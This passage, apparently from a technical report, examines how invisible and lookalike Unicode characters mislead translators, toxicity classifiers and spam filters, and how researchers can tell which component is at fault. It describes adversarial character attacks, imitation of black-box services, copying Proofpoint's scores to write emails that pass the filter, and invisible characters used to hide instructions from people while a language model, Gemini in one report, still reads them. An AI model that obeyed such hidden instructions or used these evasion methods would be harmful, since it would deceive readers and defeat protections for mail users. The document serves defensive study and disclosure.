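If an altered character does reach the model, the researcher may not be able to tell from the tokens alone which component to repair. A component is faulty if repairing it alone makes the failure disappear, so the researcher has to repair each one separately. This requires a second version of normalisation with the missing rule added and a second version of the model retrained on altered text. The researcher then tests all four combinations of normalisation and model on the same altered sentences.

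In a constructed example, the original system gets 90% of clean sentences right. Its accuracy on sentences with zero-width characters is:

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original normalisation | 40% | 45% |
| Repaired normalisation | 90% | 91% |

Here the fault is in preprocessing. The new rule restores the accuracy by itself, while retraining gains only five points. A second system might give these results:

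| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original normalisation | 40% | 88% |
| Repaired normalisation | 90% | 91% |

Either repair is now enough on its own, so there is no single fault. If a vendor added the rule, saw the accuracy return to 90% and called the failure a preprocessing bug, they would miss that the model was also at fault.

The difference between the two systems is what statisticians call an interaction. If $a_{00}$ is the accuracy with no repair, $a_{10}$ with repaired normalisation, $a_{01}$ with the retrained model and $a_{11}$ with both, the interaction is

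$$I = (a_{11} - a_{01}) - (a_{10} - a_{00})$$

For the first system, this is $(91 - 45) - (90 - 40) = -4$, so the new rule helps about as much with the retrained model as with the original one. For the second, it is $(91 - 88) - (90 - 40) = -47$, because retraining the model leaves the rule almost nothing to fix.

The results could also be 40% with no repair, 55% with repaired normalisation, 52% with the retrained model and 90% with both. This might happen if the altered sentences contained both homoglyphs and typing errors, and the normalisation rule handled only the homoglyphs while retraining helped only with the typing errors. Neither repair alone removes the failure, so no single component would count as a fault, and the researcher should report that the system needs both repairs.

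With a rule that deletes invisible characters, the bottom row of each table must equal the models' accuracy on clean text. Only the top right cell, with the original normalisation and the retrained model, distinguishes the two systems. It's also the hardest cell to measure fairly, because a score of 45% could mean that retraining can't help or that the researcher didn't retrain the model enough.

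Training on increasing amounts of altered text helps tell these apart. If training on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 altered sentences gives scores of 44%, 45% and 45%, retraining has probably reached its limit. If the scores are 44%, 58% and 71%, more training would probably help further. The researcher should test on words that weren't altered in the training text, and compare the result with that of a model given the same amount of extra training on clean text. With 200 test sentences, the 95% margin around a score of 45% is about seven points, so the gain from 40% to 45% could be due to chance.

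Retraining is unnecessary if an altered text produces the same token numbers as an ordinary text with a different correct answer, because no model can get both right. This happens with the reordered account number if preprocessing drops its control characters.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) explored both kinds of repair for letters replaced with lookalikes. Rule-based recovery changes the letters back before the model processes the text, while adversarial training uses altered text to train the model. The paper also tried representing each character by its appearance, so that lookalikes would have similar representations from the start. A full repair experiment would test this change with and without the other two.

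### Drawing the text and reading it back

Boucher and colleagues proposed one fix for all four classes of change. The service draws the text as an image, reads the image with text-recognition software and passes the result to the original model. The model then receives the same text for any two inputs that look identical when displayed.

They tested this on the Fairseq translator with the 500 altered sentences per class they had already made. It stopped all the attacks with invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and strongly reduced the effect of most homoglyph attacks. The homoglyph results were weaker because the software misread lookalike characters more often than ordinary letters.

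The software sometimes misread clean text too, which lowered the baseline BLEU score by 6.2%. If that drop is relative, a system that scored 40 would fall to about 37.5. Some correct translations presumably got worse, so this isn't a clean repair under the definition of a fault.

The test covers only one combination in the two-by-two table, repaired normalisation with the original model. Boucher and colleagues didn't retrain the translator on altered text, so their result doesn't show whether the Fairseq model was also at fault.

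The test doesn't isolate the effect of text recognition either. Before drawing each sentence, a Python program resolved its control sequences. That step may have applied the backspaces and put reordered letters in their display order, so an ordinary rule may have fixed two of the four classes before text recognition began. Another rule could have deleted the invisible characters. A researcher could compare the full pipeline with one that has only these rules. If both did equally well on these three classes, handling homoglyphs would be the only benefit of text recognition to weigh against the loss in BLEU.

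Homoglyphs are the hardest class to fix with rules, because someone has to decide which of Unicode's many thousands of characters look alike. Invisible characters are easy to delete, but if an application has to keep them, Boucher and colleagues recommend adding them to the tokenizer's vocabulary. This avoids the unknown token, but the model still needs training on the new entries, so the fix changes both the tokenizer and the model.

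All the altered sentences came from searches against the unrepaired translator. An attacker who knew about the text recognition would search for changes that survived it.

### Accents that the software misreads

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, ran that kind of search using combining diacritical marks, code points that add an accent to the letter before them. These marks are visible, but the change to the picture is small. The team placed up to five in each text and generated 500 examples for each number of marks. For text recognition they used TrOCR, a Microsoft model:

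| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Edits between input and output | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then the Fairseq English-French translator | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxicity classifier | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German-English translator that reads images directly | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question-answering model that reads code points directly | F1, overlap with the right answer | 67.6 | 5.0 |

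With only two marks, IBM's classifier got fewer than half of the comments right. By contrast, in a survey with 194 usable responses, between 80.4% and 99.5% of people correctly judged whether each of 12 marked sentences was toxic.

TrOCR changed characters other than the marks. Its output would have matched the original sentence if it had dropped all five marks, or the marked sentence if it had recognised them, but its distance from both grew with the number of marks. Dropping five marks would also account for only five of the average of 12 edits.

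IBM's classifier probably didn't need protection from these marks. The uncased BERT tokenizer normally splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a combining accent, then deletes every character in Unicode category Mn, which includes all the marks in the study. Without text recognition, "coward" with an accent over the o would therefore become plain "coward" before it reached the model. With text recognition in front, TrOCR might read the accented o as a 6, and the tokenizer would receive "c6ward", which it couldn't fix by removing accents.

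In that case, the repair introduced a fault, because text recognition protects the classifier from homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions but turns a harmless accent into a wrong letter. This conclusion comes from the tokenizer's code, and confirming it would require running the marked comments through IBM's classifier with and without TrOCR. The Fairseq translator's usual preprocessing doesn't strip accents, so marks might harm it even without TrOCR, which may simply have failed to help.

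Boucher, Blessing and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks in the range U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text. This range covers every mark in their attack, but an accent can survive if the service applies NFC first. For example, NFC turns an e followed by U+0301 into U+00E9, which is outside the range.

The rule can also damage correct text. French distinguishes "pêcher" (to fish) from "pécher" (to sin), but the rule turns both into "pecher" if a document stores the accents as combining marks. For applications that need accents, the team suggests training the recognition model on marked text instead. They warn that the model might learn to identify characters that people can no longer read.

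Images also cause problems unrelated to accents. The model accepts images of only one size, so a long text has to be split across several, and a false space can appear where one image ends. If the cut fell in the middle of "bank", the service could produce "ba nk" from a clean sentence. The font, the letter size and the position of the cuts all affect the text that reaches the model, so a researcher who has the weights but not these settings can't reproduce the failure.

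Recognition software that has been tampered with could add the invisible characters it is supposed to remove. In *Invisible Threats*, a patch on an image triggers this behaviour. A service that draws its own images gives outsiders less opportunity to add one, though the vendor would still have to trust the software's supplier.

### From a stand-in model to a closed service

Each of these experiments requires access to the preprocessing or the model. A researcher studying a closed translator has to run them on a stand-in model and argue that the service fails for the same reason.

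Researchers can train a stand-in on the service's own translations. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to translation services from Google, Bing and Systran, then trained models to reproduce the German translations. They estimated that the data for one such model could cost as little as $10.

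The imitations were used to find adversarial examples, which were then tried on the real services. A word-flip attack replaced a few input tokens to turn one German word in the translation into its opposite. A nonsense attack made the input as meaningless as possible without changing the translation.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the service against human translations | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
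| BLEU of the imitation against human translations | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| BLEU between the service and its imitation | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Successful word flips that also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Successful nonsense attacks that also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The imitations were about as good as the services and agreed with them closely. For comparison, two models that Wallace and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 BLEU against each other, though on a smaller German-English test.

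The systems agreed on ordinary sentences but didn't share most of their failures. The word-flip attack succeeded on the Google imitation for 175 of 200 sentences, and about 38 of those attacks also worked on Google Translate. For the other 137 or so, explaining the imitation's error would have explained an error that the service didn't make. The test counted only one particular wrong word as a success, so some of the failed attacks may have caused other errors.

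Some failures also carry over between systems when neither was copied from the other. When Wallace and colleagues attacked an ordinary translator trained on public data, 8.8% of the successful attacks also worked on Google. Two models trained on separate halves of another dataset shared 11.5% of successful attacks. Similar designs and training text are enough to produce some shared errors, which is one reason the transfer of attacks between Google and Microsoft in *Bad Characters* didn't identify a common fault.

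These rates date from April 2020 and come from attacks that replaced tokens with other ordinary tokens. An imitation is even less reliable for predicting how the service handles invisible characters. Its training sentences came from existing text collections, which contain few zero-width spaces (U+200B), so it learns almost nothing about how the service treats them. Its own handling of them depends mainly on the tokenizer the researcher chose.

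Adding altered sentences to the queries would make the imitation's output more like the service's but wouldn't reveal which component caused an error. Suppose the service replaces U+200B with a space, as the imaginary service B does, and returns "La ba nk ouvre à neuf heures." An imitation that passes the character to its model could learn to return the same French. The error would then come from the model in the imitation, but from normalisation in the service. An imitation learns the combined effect of $N$, $T$, $M$ and $D$, and can divide the work between them differently from the service.

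A shared failure is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause when many causes would produce it. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a service fails for the same reason as the stand-in or for a different one. If the service would fail on a given sentence 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, seeing it fail raises the probability of a shared cause to only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

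An open model is more useful when its code lets a researcher make an unusual prediction. For example, if a closed toxicity filter cleans text as BERT does, it should give the sentence with five hidden backspaces the same score as "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." typed out. If the two scores agree to four decimal places, the match is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a filter without that cleaning rule would produce such a match 1% of the time. If the researcher started at even odds, the match would raise the probability that the filter uses the rule to about 99%, provided that the backspaces reached it. A filter that carried out the backspaces would instead give the altered sentence the same score as "You are a coward and a fool."

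## Spam filters that do not show their verdict

A mail filter on the recipient's server usually returns no result to the sender, while a closed toxicity filter at least returns a score. If the server accepts a message, the sender sees the same response whether the message goes to the inbox, the spam folder or quarantine. A researcher can open an account with the provider and check where the message lands, but this gives only a yes or no for that account.

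The verdict depends on more than the text. A filter may consider the sender's reputation, the links, the number of similar messages arriving at the same time, and what recipients did with earlier ones. Other filters that handle the message may add their own verdicts.

Suppose a researcher sends a typical loan advert from a new domain on Monday, and it lands in a test account's spam folder. On Tuesday they send it again with a few invisible characters added, and it reaches the inbox. The characters may have misled the text model. But the domain was also a day older, the provider may have updated its rules overnight, and the researcher may have opened Monday's message, which a filter could count as a sign of interest. The characters could also have affected a different component, such as one that recognises known spam by a fingerprint of its text, in which case the text model might have scored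 both messages the same.

### How an open filter reaches its verdict

SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, makes this calculation visible. As SpamAssassin's developers describe it, the program combines tests of the headers and text with blocklists, shared databases of known spam and a Bayesian filter, which uses the words in earlier mail to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam. Each test $i$ that matches adds its score $s_i$, and the message counts as spam if the total reaches a threshold $t$:

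$$\sum_i s_i \geq t$$

SpamAssassin's default threshold is 5, but its manual suggests a more cautious 8 or 10 for internet providers. The rules and their default scores are public, so an administrator can see which tests matched and how much each contributed.

An error in one test often leaves the verdict unchanged. In December 2017, a contributor to SpamAssassin's bug tracker examined a badly formed message that three rules had matched by mistake. The scores of the correct matches added up to 5.3, so the filter would have marked the message as spam even without the three errors. At a provider with a threshold of 8, the correct matches alone would not have been enough, so the same errors could have decided the verdict.

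A 2020 SpamAssassin discussion, *U+1D5B5 MATHEMATICAL SANS-SERIF*, shows how developers handle a report with too little evidence. A user complained that the filter had missed the word "Viagra" in a subject line because the spammer had written it in lookalike letters meant for mathematics. One developer asked for the whole message because he needed its total score to know whether a better rule would have made any difference. The user refused because the message contained personal data, and gave conflicting accounts of how the subject line had been encoded.

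The developers added the mathematical letters to their rules anyway. Someone tested the change and found that it triggered a rule worth 0.8 points. The extra 0.8 points would push a message with 4.5 points over the default threshold, but a message with 2 points would still get through. Nobody in the discussion could tell which case applied to the original message.

Open code also lets people trace an error to a single line. In SpamAssassin's *Bayes.pm, DECOMPOSE_BODY_TOKENS and Unicode*, a user reported that the Bayesian filter deleted almost all Cyrillic letters when it generated simplified variants of a word, because one expression in the code recognised only Latin letters and digits as parts of words. The user attached a patch. With a closed filter, the user might have noticed that it missed a lot of Russian spam, but could not have found the expression.

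One component of a spam filter can detect a trick that misleads another. An older report, SpamAssassin's *RFE*, describes a spam message padded with harmless words in a white font. A rule detected the invisible text, but the Bayesian filter still counted the hidden words, and SpamAssassin classified the message as ordinary mail. The report suggests giving the tokenizer two versions of the text, one containing only the visible words.

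Scammers also use zero-width characters against filters. The security company LevelBlue describes a scam email with zero-width non-joiners (U+200C) scattered through its words. In January 2019, *commit f03ded0* made Rspamd, another open-source filter, ignore invisible spaces and mark the messages that contained them. That version checked for U+200B. *Commit d43bc62* (Stakhov, 2019) added U+200C on 14 January, and *commit 1a00212* (Stakhov, 2019) extended the list again a week later. Anyone can look up how Rspamd treated a character on a given date.

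Probe pairs are harder to interpret when a filter both ignores a character and marks the message that contained it. After Rspamd drops the zero-width space, "fun⟨U+200B⟩ding" and "funding" are the same text, but only the first message carries the mark. A later rule can add points for that mark, so the altered message can be classified as spam when the plain one is not. An outsider who compared only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't remove the character.

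### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

Closed filters sometimes reveal part of their calculation. Proofpoint's mail filter, Email Protection, can write spam scores into a message's headers, the lines of technical data that mail programs normally hide. In 2019, researchers collected these scores and trained a model to predict them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610* (2020), an entry in a vulnerability database, credits Nick Landers and one other person. The method is similar to imitating a translation service, except that the copy predicts a number instead of a sentence.

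Senders could get these scores from bounce messages, without anyone at the receiving organisation opening the original message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some customers' installations passed on mail for addresses that didn't exist. The next server then returned a bounce message that could include the header with the scores.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws called CVE, states that the copied model lets an attacker write emails that get better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". The entry doesn't claim that anyone achieved this goal. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a repost of a case study from MITRE's ATLAS collection, goes further and states that the researchers, who worked at Silent Break Security, got emails past the live system.

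Proofpoint objected that a better score on the copied model doesn't mean a message will be delivered. The copied score was an interim one that the product doesn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updates its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also ran a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

These are good objections. If the final score has several parts, lowering one part by two points does not change the verdict on a message six points over the threshold. A model trained on scores from one engine also can't predict the verdicts of another engine that adapts to each recipient. But an interim score that is "not used directly" could still affect the verdict indirectly, because it normally feeds into a later score. Frequent updates make the copy outdated only if they change the scores it has learned,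 and a rule added for a new scam might not change the scores of most words.

Outsiders can check some of these claims, and Proofpoint's customers can check more:

| Claim | Made by | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The headers contained scores | Researchers; Proofpoint agrees | Anyone who received a message with the header |
| A model can learn to predict the scores | Researchers | Anyone can examine the published code; a customer can compare its predictions with new scores |
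| Better scores got emails past the live filter | ATLAS case study | Only someone with the filter's records from that time |
| The score was interim and did not block spam directly | Proofpoint | Proofpoint; a customer can test how well the score predicts the verdict |
| Rules change every five minutes | Proofpoint | A customer can score one saved message repeatedly and see whether the result changes |
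| Most customers ran the second engine | Proofpoint | Only Proofpoint |

Proofpoint and MITRE both give the flaw an official severity rating of 3.7 out of 10, which is low, for a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it rates the exposure of the scores and assumes no further harm from spam that gets through. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the weakness as "incorrect comparison", a label too general to identify a faulty component.

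Proofpoint mainly recommended rejecting mail for non-existent addresses before passing it on, which prevents the bounces but keeps the header on delivered mail. Customers could optionally stop adding the header. This hides the scores from anyone with a mailbox behind the filter, but it also removes diagnostic evidence. Proofpoint says that customers mainly use the header to see scoring results in other services. If a user later reports that an odd-looking message got through, the administrator can no longer tell from the saved message whether its spam score was unusually low or some other part of the system let it pass. An administrator who removes the header should therefore log the same scores internally, with the time and the rule version.

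### Google's replacement of Gmail's text encoder

A vendor, unlike outsiders, can replace one component of the filter. Google did this with a Gmail spam model. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a text encoder that replaces the tokenizer and does part of the model's work. It has no vocabulary, so it never produces an unknown token.

RETVec works on one word at a time:

1. It replaces each of the first 16 characters with its code point. The letter b, for example, becomes 98.
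2. It writes each code point as 24 binary digits, which gives $16 \times 24 = 384$ digits per word.
3. A small neural network turns the 384 digits into 256 numbers, which the main model receives as its input.

The small network was trained on words from 157 languages, most of them with added typing errors, and learned to give a misspelt word nearly the same 256 numbers as the correct one. A subword tokenizer may split "funding" and "fudning" into quite different pieces, whereas RETVec should give the model similar inputs for both.

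To compare RETVec with other encoders, Bursztein and colleagues trained the same small model to sort news articles by topic, changing only the encoder. They then ran three published character-level attacks on 1,000 articles. The averages were:

| Encoder | Accuracy before the attacks | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| Byte pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
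| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec without its small network | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

The last two rows show that the binary encoding accounts for nearly all the improvement in this test. The network trained on typing errors reduced successful attacks by less than one percentage point. RETVec is only a partial repair, because the attacks still succeeded on almost half the articles.

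For the Gmail test, the team trained a model from Google's spam filter with RETVec in place of SentencePiece and kept everything else the same. They compared the new and old versions on an internal set of emails, with both set to misclassify 0.80% of ordinary mail as spam. RETVec raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51%, and the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed.

Read as percentage points, these two figures give the share of spam that the old version missed:

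$$\frac{0.51}{0.38} \approx 1.34\%$$

The old version missed about 134 out of 10,000 spam messages and the new one missed about 83, so the detection rate rose from about 98.7% to 99.2%.

Google (2023) later announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline. If the rate was already near 98.7%, a 38% increase would take it well above 100%, so the figure most likely refers to a reduction in missed spam, as in the paper. The announcement also reports 19.4% fewer false positives (ordinary messages wrongly treated as spam), but doesn't give the original number.

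A filter can always catch more spam by lowering its threshold, but it then produces more false positives. Google reports catching more spam with fewer false positives, so a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. However, the deployed system may have changed in ways other than its encoder. Google says in its announcement that RETVec allowed it to use a smaller main model, and that the model's use of Google's specialised AI chips fell by 83%. The controlled comparison in the paper is therefore better evidence about the encoder than the results from the live service.

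The Gmail result is good evidence that the way this model encoded text limited how much spam it caught, but weaker evidence about the effect of invisible or lookalike characters. The test emails were real spam of many kinds, and Google doesn't report separate results for messages with altered characters. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary misspellings or from languages that the old encoder handled badly.

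The test also doesn't show whether a simpler repair would have worked. Google could have tested this by keeping SentencePiece and adding a normalisation rule that removed invisible characters and replaced lookalikes. If this had caught most of the same extra spam, the lack of normalisation would explain much of the weakness. RETVec changes both the tokenizer and the first part of the model, so its success doesn't show how much each change helped. Outsiders can repeat the news experiment with the published code, but only Google can repeat the Gmail one.

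### A phishing campaign in 2026

Microsoft (2026), a newer insider account published in September, describes phishing emails that offered business loans and had an invisible character, U+E0020, inside words such as "funding". The character belongs to a block of invisible copies of ordinary letters and symbols, which AI security researchers had made well known as a way to hide instructions that a language model would read and a person wouldn't see. Microsoft found the campaign while looking for such instructions, but the emails it examined contained none and used the characters only to split words.

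Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign used the technique heavily until mid-May, mostly on weekdays. Microsoft says its filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that didn't depend on catching the invisible characters. These layers included checks on the reputation of senders and links, machine-learning classification and checks for impersonated brands.

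This shows that the filter as a whole worked well, but not whether the characters misled the text model. If the reputation of the sender's domain was enough to flag a message, the text model could have failed completely without changing the verdict. Microsoft doesn't report how each layer performed on its own, or how the same emails would have scored without the characters. The remaining share could also matter, since 1% of the 2.37 million messages on the busiest day Microsoft reports would be 23,700.

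The campaign's delivery rates would be hard to interpret even if Microsoft published them. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform whose good reputation may have helped some emails reach the inbox. Comparing the months with and without the invisible characters wouldn't isolate the characters' effect, because the campaign also changed in other ways, according to Microsoft.

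ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that when it tested its own moderation system, messages with invisible characters got the same verdicts as matched messages without them, but it gave no numbers. A system that wrongly approves both versions would also pass this test. Most of the campaign's emails had passed through ActiveCampaign's infrastructure, so its moderation must have approved many of them or never checked them. The test also concerns outgoing mail, so it doesn't show what the recipients' filters would do.

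### A matched test for administrators

An administrator who runs a filter can do a better test, because they can control the sender and read the verdict. To vary the text and the sender separately, they take a set of known spam messages and make four versions of each: with and without the altered characters, each from both an established and a new sender. Everything else stays the same, including the links, the attachments and the recipient's history.

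The test should run on a separate copy of the filter. Sending hundreds of spam messages through the live system could damage the reputation of the test domains, and the filter might learn from the first messages and treat later ones differently. On a copy, the administrator can supply stored reputation data and restore the original state after each message. The administrator should also test all four versions against the same filter rules. If the filter has to update during the test, sending the versions in random order prevents one from always coming last.

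People should choose the spam messages without looking at the filter's verdicts, because using only messages the filter caught could make the altered versions look better by chance.

In a constructed example, the administrator tests 200 spam messages in all four versions. The table shows how many reach the inbox:

| | Unaltered text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| New sender | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) |
| Established sender | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |

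The altered characters add 50 percentage points for established senders but only 2 for new ones. The difference, 48 points, is the interaction between text and sender. The filter blocks almost everything from new senders anyway, so someone who tested only new senders would conclude that the characters hardly matter.

The opposite mistake is to change both the sender and the characters at once. A researcher might send the plain message from a new domain and the altered one from an established account, and see delivery rise from 1% to 60%. Changing only the sender adds 9 points, and changing only the characters adds 2. The other 48 points appear only when both change, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 59-point increase to the characters.

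The number of messages matters for an interaction even more than for a simple difference, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four rates. If the four groups were independent, the 95% margin would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n}}$$

where $p_j$ is the delivery rate in each group and $n$ is the number of messages per group. With 200 messages, the margin on the 48 points is about 8 points. With 20 messages, it is about 27. Using the same messages in all four groups changes the margin somewhat, so the administrator should calculate it from the differences for each message.

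An interaction in the delivery rates doesn't mean that the text model treats the two senders differently. Simple addition and a threshold can produce one. Here are constructed scores for a single message, with a spam threshold of 5:

| Version | Text score | Sender score | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sender, unaltered | 5 | 4 | 9 | Spam |
| New sender, altered | 3 | 4 | 7 | Spam |
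| Established sender, unaltered | 5 | 1 | 6 | Spam |
| Established sender, altered | 3 | 1 | 4 | Delivered |

The characters lower the text score by two points for both senders, but the verdict changes for only one. An administrator who sees only verdicts might look for a fault in how the filter combines text and sender, although the change was in the text score.

Some rules combine the sender with the text. Sublime Security's public rule *Callback phishing* (August 2026) matches only if a message comes from a free email provider, contains many zero-width characters and includes a phone number. The same text from a company's own domain wouldn't match. With such a rule, the interaction between sender and text would show in the scores as well as in the verdicts.

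The administrator should therefore save the result of every component. If the text score drops when the characters are added, the administrator can then repair normalisation and the model separately, as with an open translator. If the text score stays the same but the message no longer matches a database of known spam, its fingerprint probably changed, and retraining the text model wouldn't help.

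An administrator can find a component's contribution by keeping the scores fixed and subtracting the component's points from the total. Switching the component off is less reliable because it can also change the scores of other rules. SpamAssassin's public list of tests, for example, has separate default scores for installations with and without network checks and the Bayesian filter. If the verdict changed after the Bayesian filter was disabled, the change wouldn't show what the filter had contributed.

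Ordinary mail belongs in the test as well. Microsoft's first rule for the invisible characters in the loan emails also matched messages with the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis contain characters from the same Unicode block. A test with only spam would not have revealed these false matches. Running a few hundred ordinary messages through the repaired filter, including some in Persian or Khmer and some with emojis, would show whether it blocks mail that people want.

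## Reporting the fault and getting evidence from the vendor

An administrator who can read every component's score can often tell which part of a filter failed, but most people who find a failure see only the outputs. In their reports, they tend to claim more than the outputs can support. A typical sentence is "The service's tokenizer can't handle zero-width spaces." The writer is blaming a component they have never seen, and "can't handle" could mean one bad translation or thousands.

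### Four claims about one failure

That sentence runs together four claims that need different evidence. The last column rewrites it for each claim, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| This input gave this output | Saved bytes, request and raw reply; repeated runs of the altered and clean sentences | "On 3 March 2026, the English-French API turned ba⟨U+200B⟩nk into 'ba nk' in five runs out of five, and 'bank' into 'banque' in five out of five." |
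| This class of change causes failures at a stated rate | Sentences and positions chosen before the test; unaltered controls; a fixed rule for judging | "With one zero-width space inside a random noun, the API mistranslated 31 of 50 sentences, against 2 of the same 50 without it." |
| The service behaves as if it applied a certain rule | Probe pairs in varied contexts; a comparison that shows how often outputs match anyway | "A zero-width space and an ordinary space gave the same translation in 47 of 50 sentences, as they would if the service replaced one with the other." |
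| This component is the fault | A separate repair of each candidate, with everything else unchanged | "On the vendor's test copy, deleting the character instead of replacing it cut the failures from 31 to 2. Retraining the model alone left 29." |

The failure rate and the cause of the failures need separate evidence. If 31 of 50 test sentences fail, the range around the failure rate is about 48% to 74%. Testing 5,000 sentences would narrow that range but wouldn't show which component caused the failures. A researcher can also find good evidence of a replacement rule using only sentences that the service translates correctly.

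An outsider can rarely show which component is at fault, but they can write: "These tests don't show whether the fault is in normalisation, the model or both. The normalised text would show whether the character reached the model." The vendor's engineers then know what to look at first, and other readers know what evidence is missing.

### What happened after the disclosures

According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, Boucher and colleagues told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about their attacks before publication. When the team gave a talk about the response in 2022, only Google had acted, though they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. In his thesis, Boucher still lists Google as the only supplier that had acted.

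He doesn't name any machine-learning company that refused to treat the matter as a security flaw. The refusals he describes came from the disclosure of a related attack, Trojan Source. It uses the same kind of control characters to make program code look different to a human reviewer than to the compiler, the software that turns code into a working program.

| | Attacks on language models | Trojan Source |
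|---|---|---|
| Suppliers notified before publication | 4 | 19 |
| Route | Contacts at the companies | Companies' reporting systems, then a US coordination centre, CERT/CC |
| Rewards | The team didn't apply for any | Five organisations paid $11,232 in total |
| Changes | Google, in part | Most of the affected teams took action |
| Named refusals | None | Oracle, for Java; the Node.js project |

Oracle closed the report as "Not a Bug". It argued that the code was built to confuse reviewers, and that the Java team doesn't provide review tools. The Node.js developers pointed out that their language has no separate compiling step, so a warning would appear only when the program ran. But GitHub added a warning banner to its website, and the Rust developers added a warning to their compiler.

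Boucher suggests that the machine-learning companies did less because retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent repairs than people who build operating systems, and the press paid less attention. The time and money needed for retraining can't explain much of the inaction, because simple rules can undo three of the four classes of change without altering the model.

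The difference may also come partly from how the team reported the two problems. It didn't submit the attacks on language models to bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws, because it doubted they would accept them. For Trojan Source, it also obtained two CVE numbers, and companies gave the reports more attention once they included the numbers. MITRE issued the numbers on the day the team asked for them. According to Boucher, MITRE doesn't seem to judge whether something is really a vulnerability.

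A vendor may reverse an initial refusal. Two of the five organisations that paid for Trojan Source reports had declined at first. Some companies outsource the first reading of reports to a platform whose staff work from a fixed list of known problems. Boucher found that asking for a full-time company employee to review the report usually helped.

When several vendors share a flaw, bug bounties can discourage researchers from telling all of them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) warns of a potentially dangerous conflict between bounties and coordinated disclosure. Companies typically don't pay for flaws they hear about through CERT/CC, so a researcher earns more by reporting to each paying company separately. Vendors without a bounty may then learn of the flaw late or not at all.

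Vendors have not clearly responded better to later reports about invisible characters. Boucher and colleagues notified the operators of two commercial search engines before publishing their 2023 study, but mention no reply. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant read instructions hidden in invisible characters. Cyber Security News reports that Google answered "no action".

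Boucher also describes how security specialists and language-model developers, even within one company, may each expect the other group to act, so neither takes responsibility. In a translation service, the model's developers can say that the input was malformed, while the preprocessing team says that a good model should cope with it. If the service is like the imaginary service A, both teams have a point and either could fix the problem.

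### When the vendor fixes it without saying how

A successful fix doesn't reveal the cause, even if you know which component the vendor chose to change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Updating a model was often slow because other software depended on the pattern of its outputs. Some systems had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had produced enough data.

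They therefore recommend leaving the model alone and putting separate defences around it that engineers can update quickly. This is sensible, but a vendor that follows the advice will add a rule in front of the model even when the model is at fault. If Google confirmed that its partial fix was a new normalisation rule, we would know how the fix worked, but not whether retraining the 2021 model would also have stopped the failures.

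Other companies also lose useful information when a vendor doesn't explain the cause of a fault. Evtimov and colleagues propose a shared database of machine-learning failures, modelled on the CVE catalogue. If an entry gave only the input, the wrong output and the word "fixed", another vendor could test for the same symptom but wouldn't know whether to inspect its cleaning rules or its training data.

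Researchers should finish running their probe pairs before they notify the vendor, since an update may remove the failure before anyone has explained it. In their report, they can then ask which component the vendor changed, whether the failures stopped when only that component changed, whether ordinary translations stayed the same, and which other products use the component.

### Access that would settle the question

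Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that companies generally let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or give them no access. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. With a model's weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, examine its internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. Documents about its development and deployment help them decide what to test.

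Some checks do need that much. AI News describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model during training. The scanner needs the weights and the tokenizer, so nobody can use it directly on a model that is available only through an API. Tracing a zero-width space takes less. Several forms of access would help:

| Access | What it would show | What attackers could learn | Trade secrets exposed | Cost to the vendor |
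|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised text or tokens with each output | What reached the tokenizer or the model | Which characters survive cleaning | Few per reply, but many replies reveal the rules or vocabulary | One more field to support |
| Fixed version names for each component | Whether a failure stopped when only one component changed | Which old versions still have a weakness | Almost none | High, if old versions stay available |
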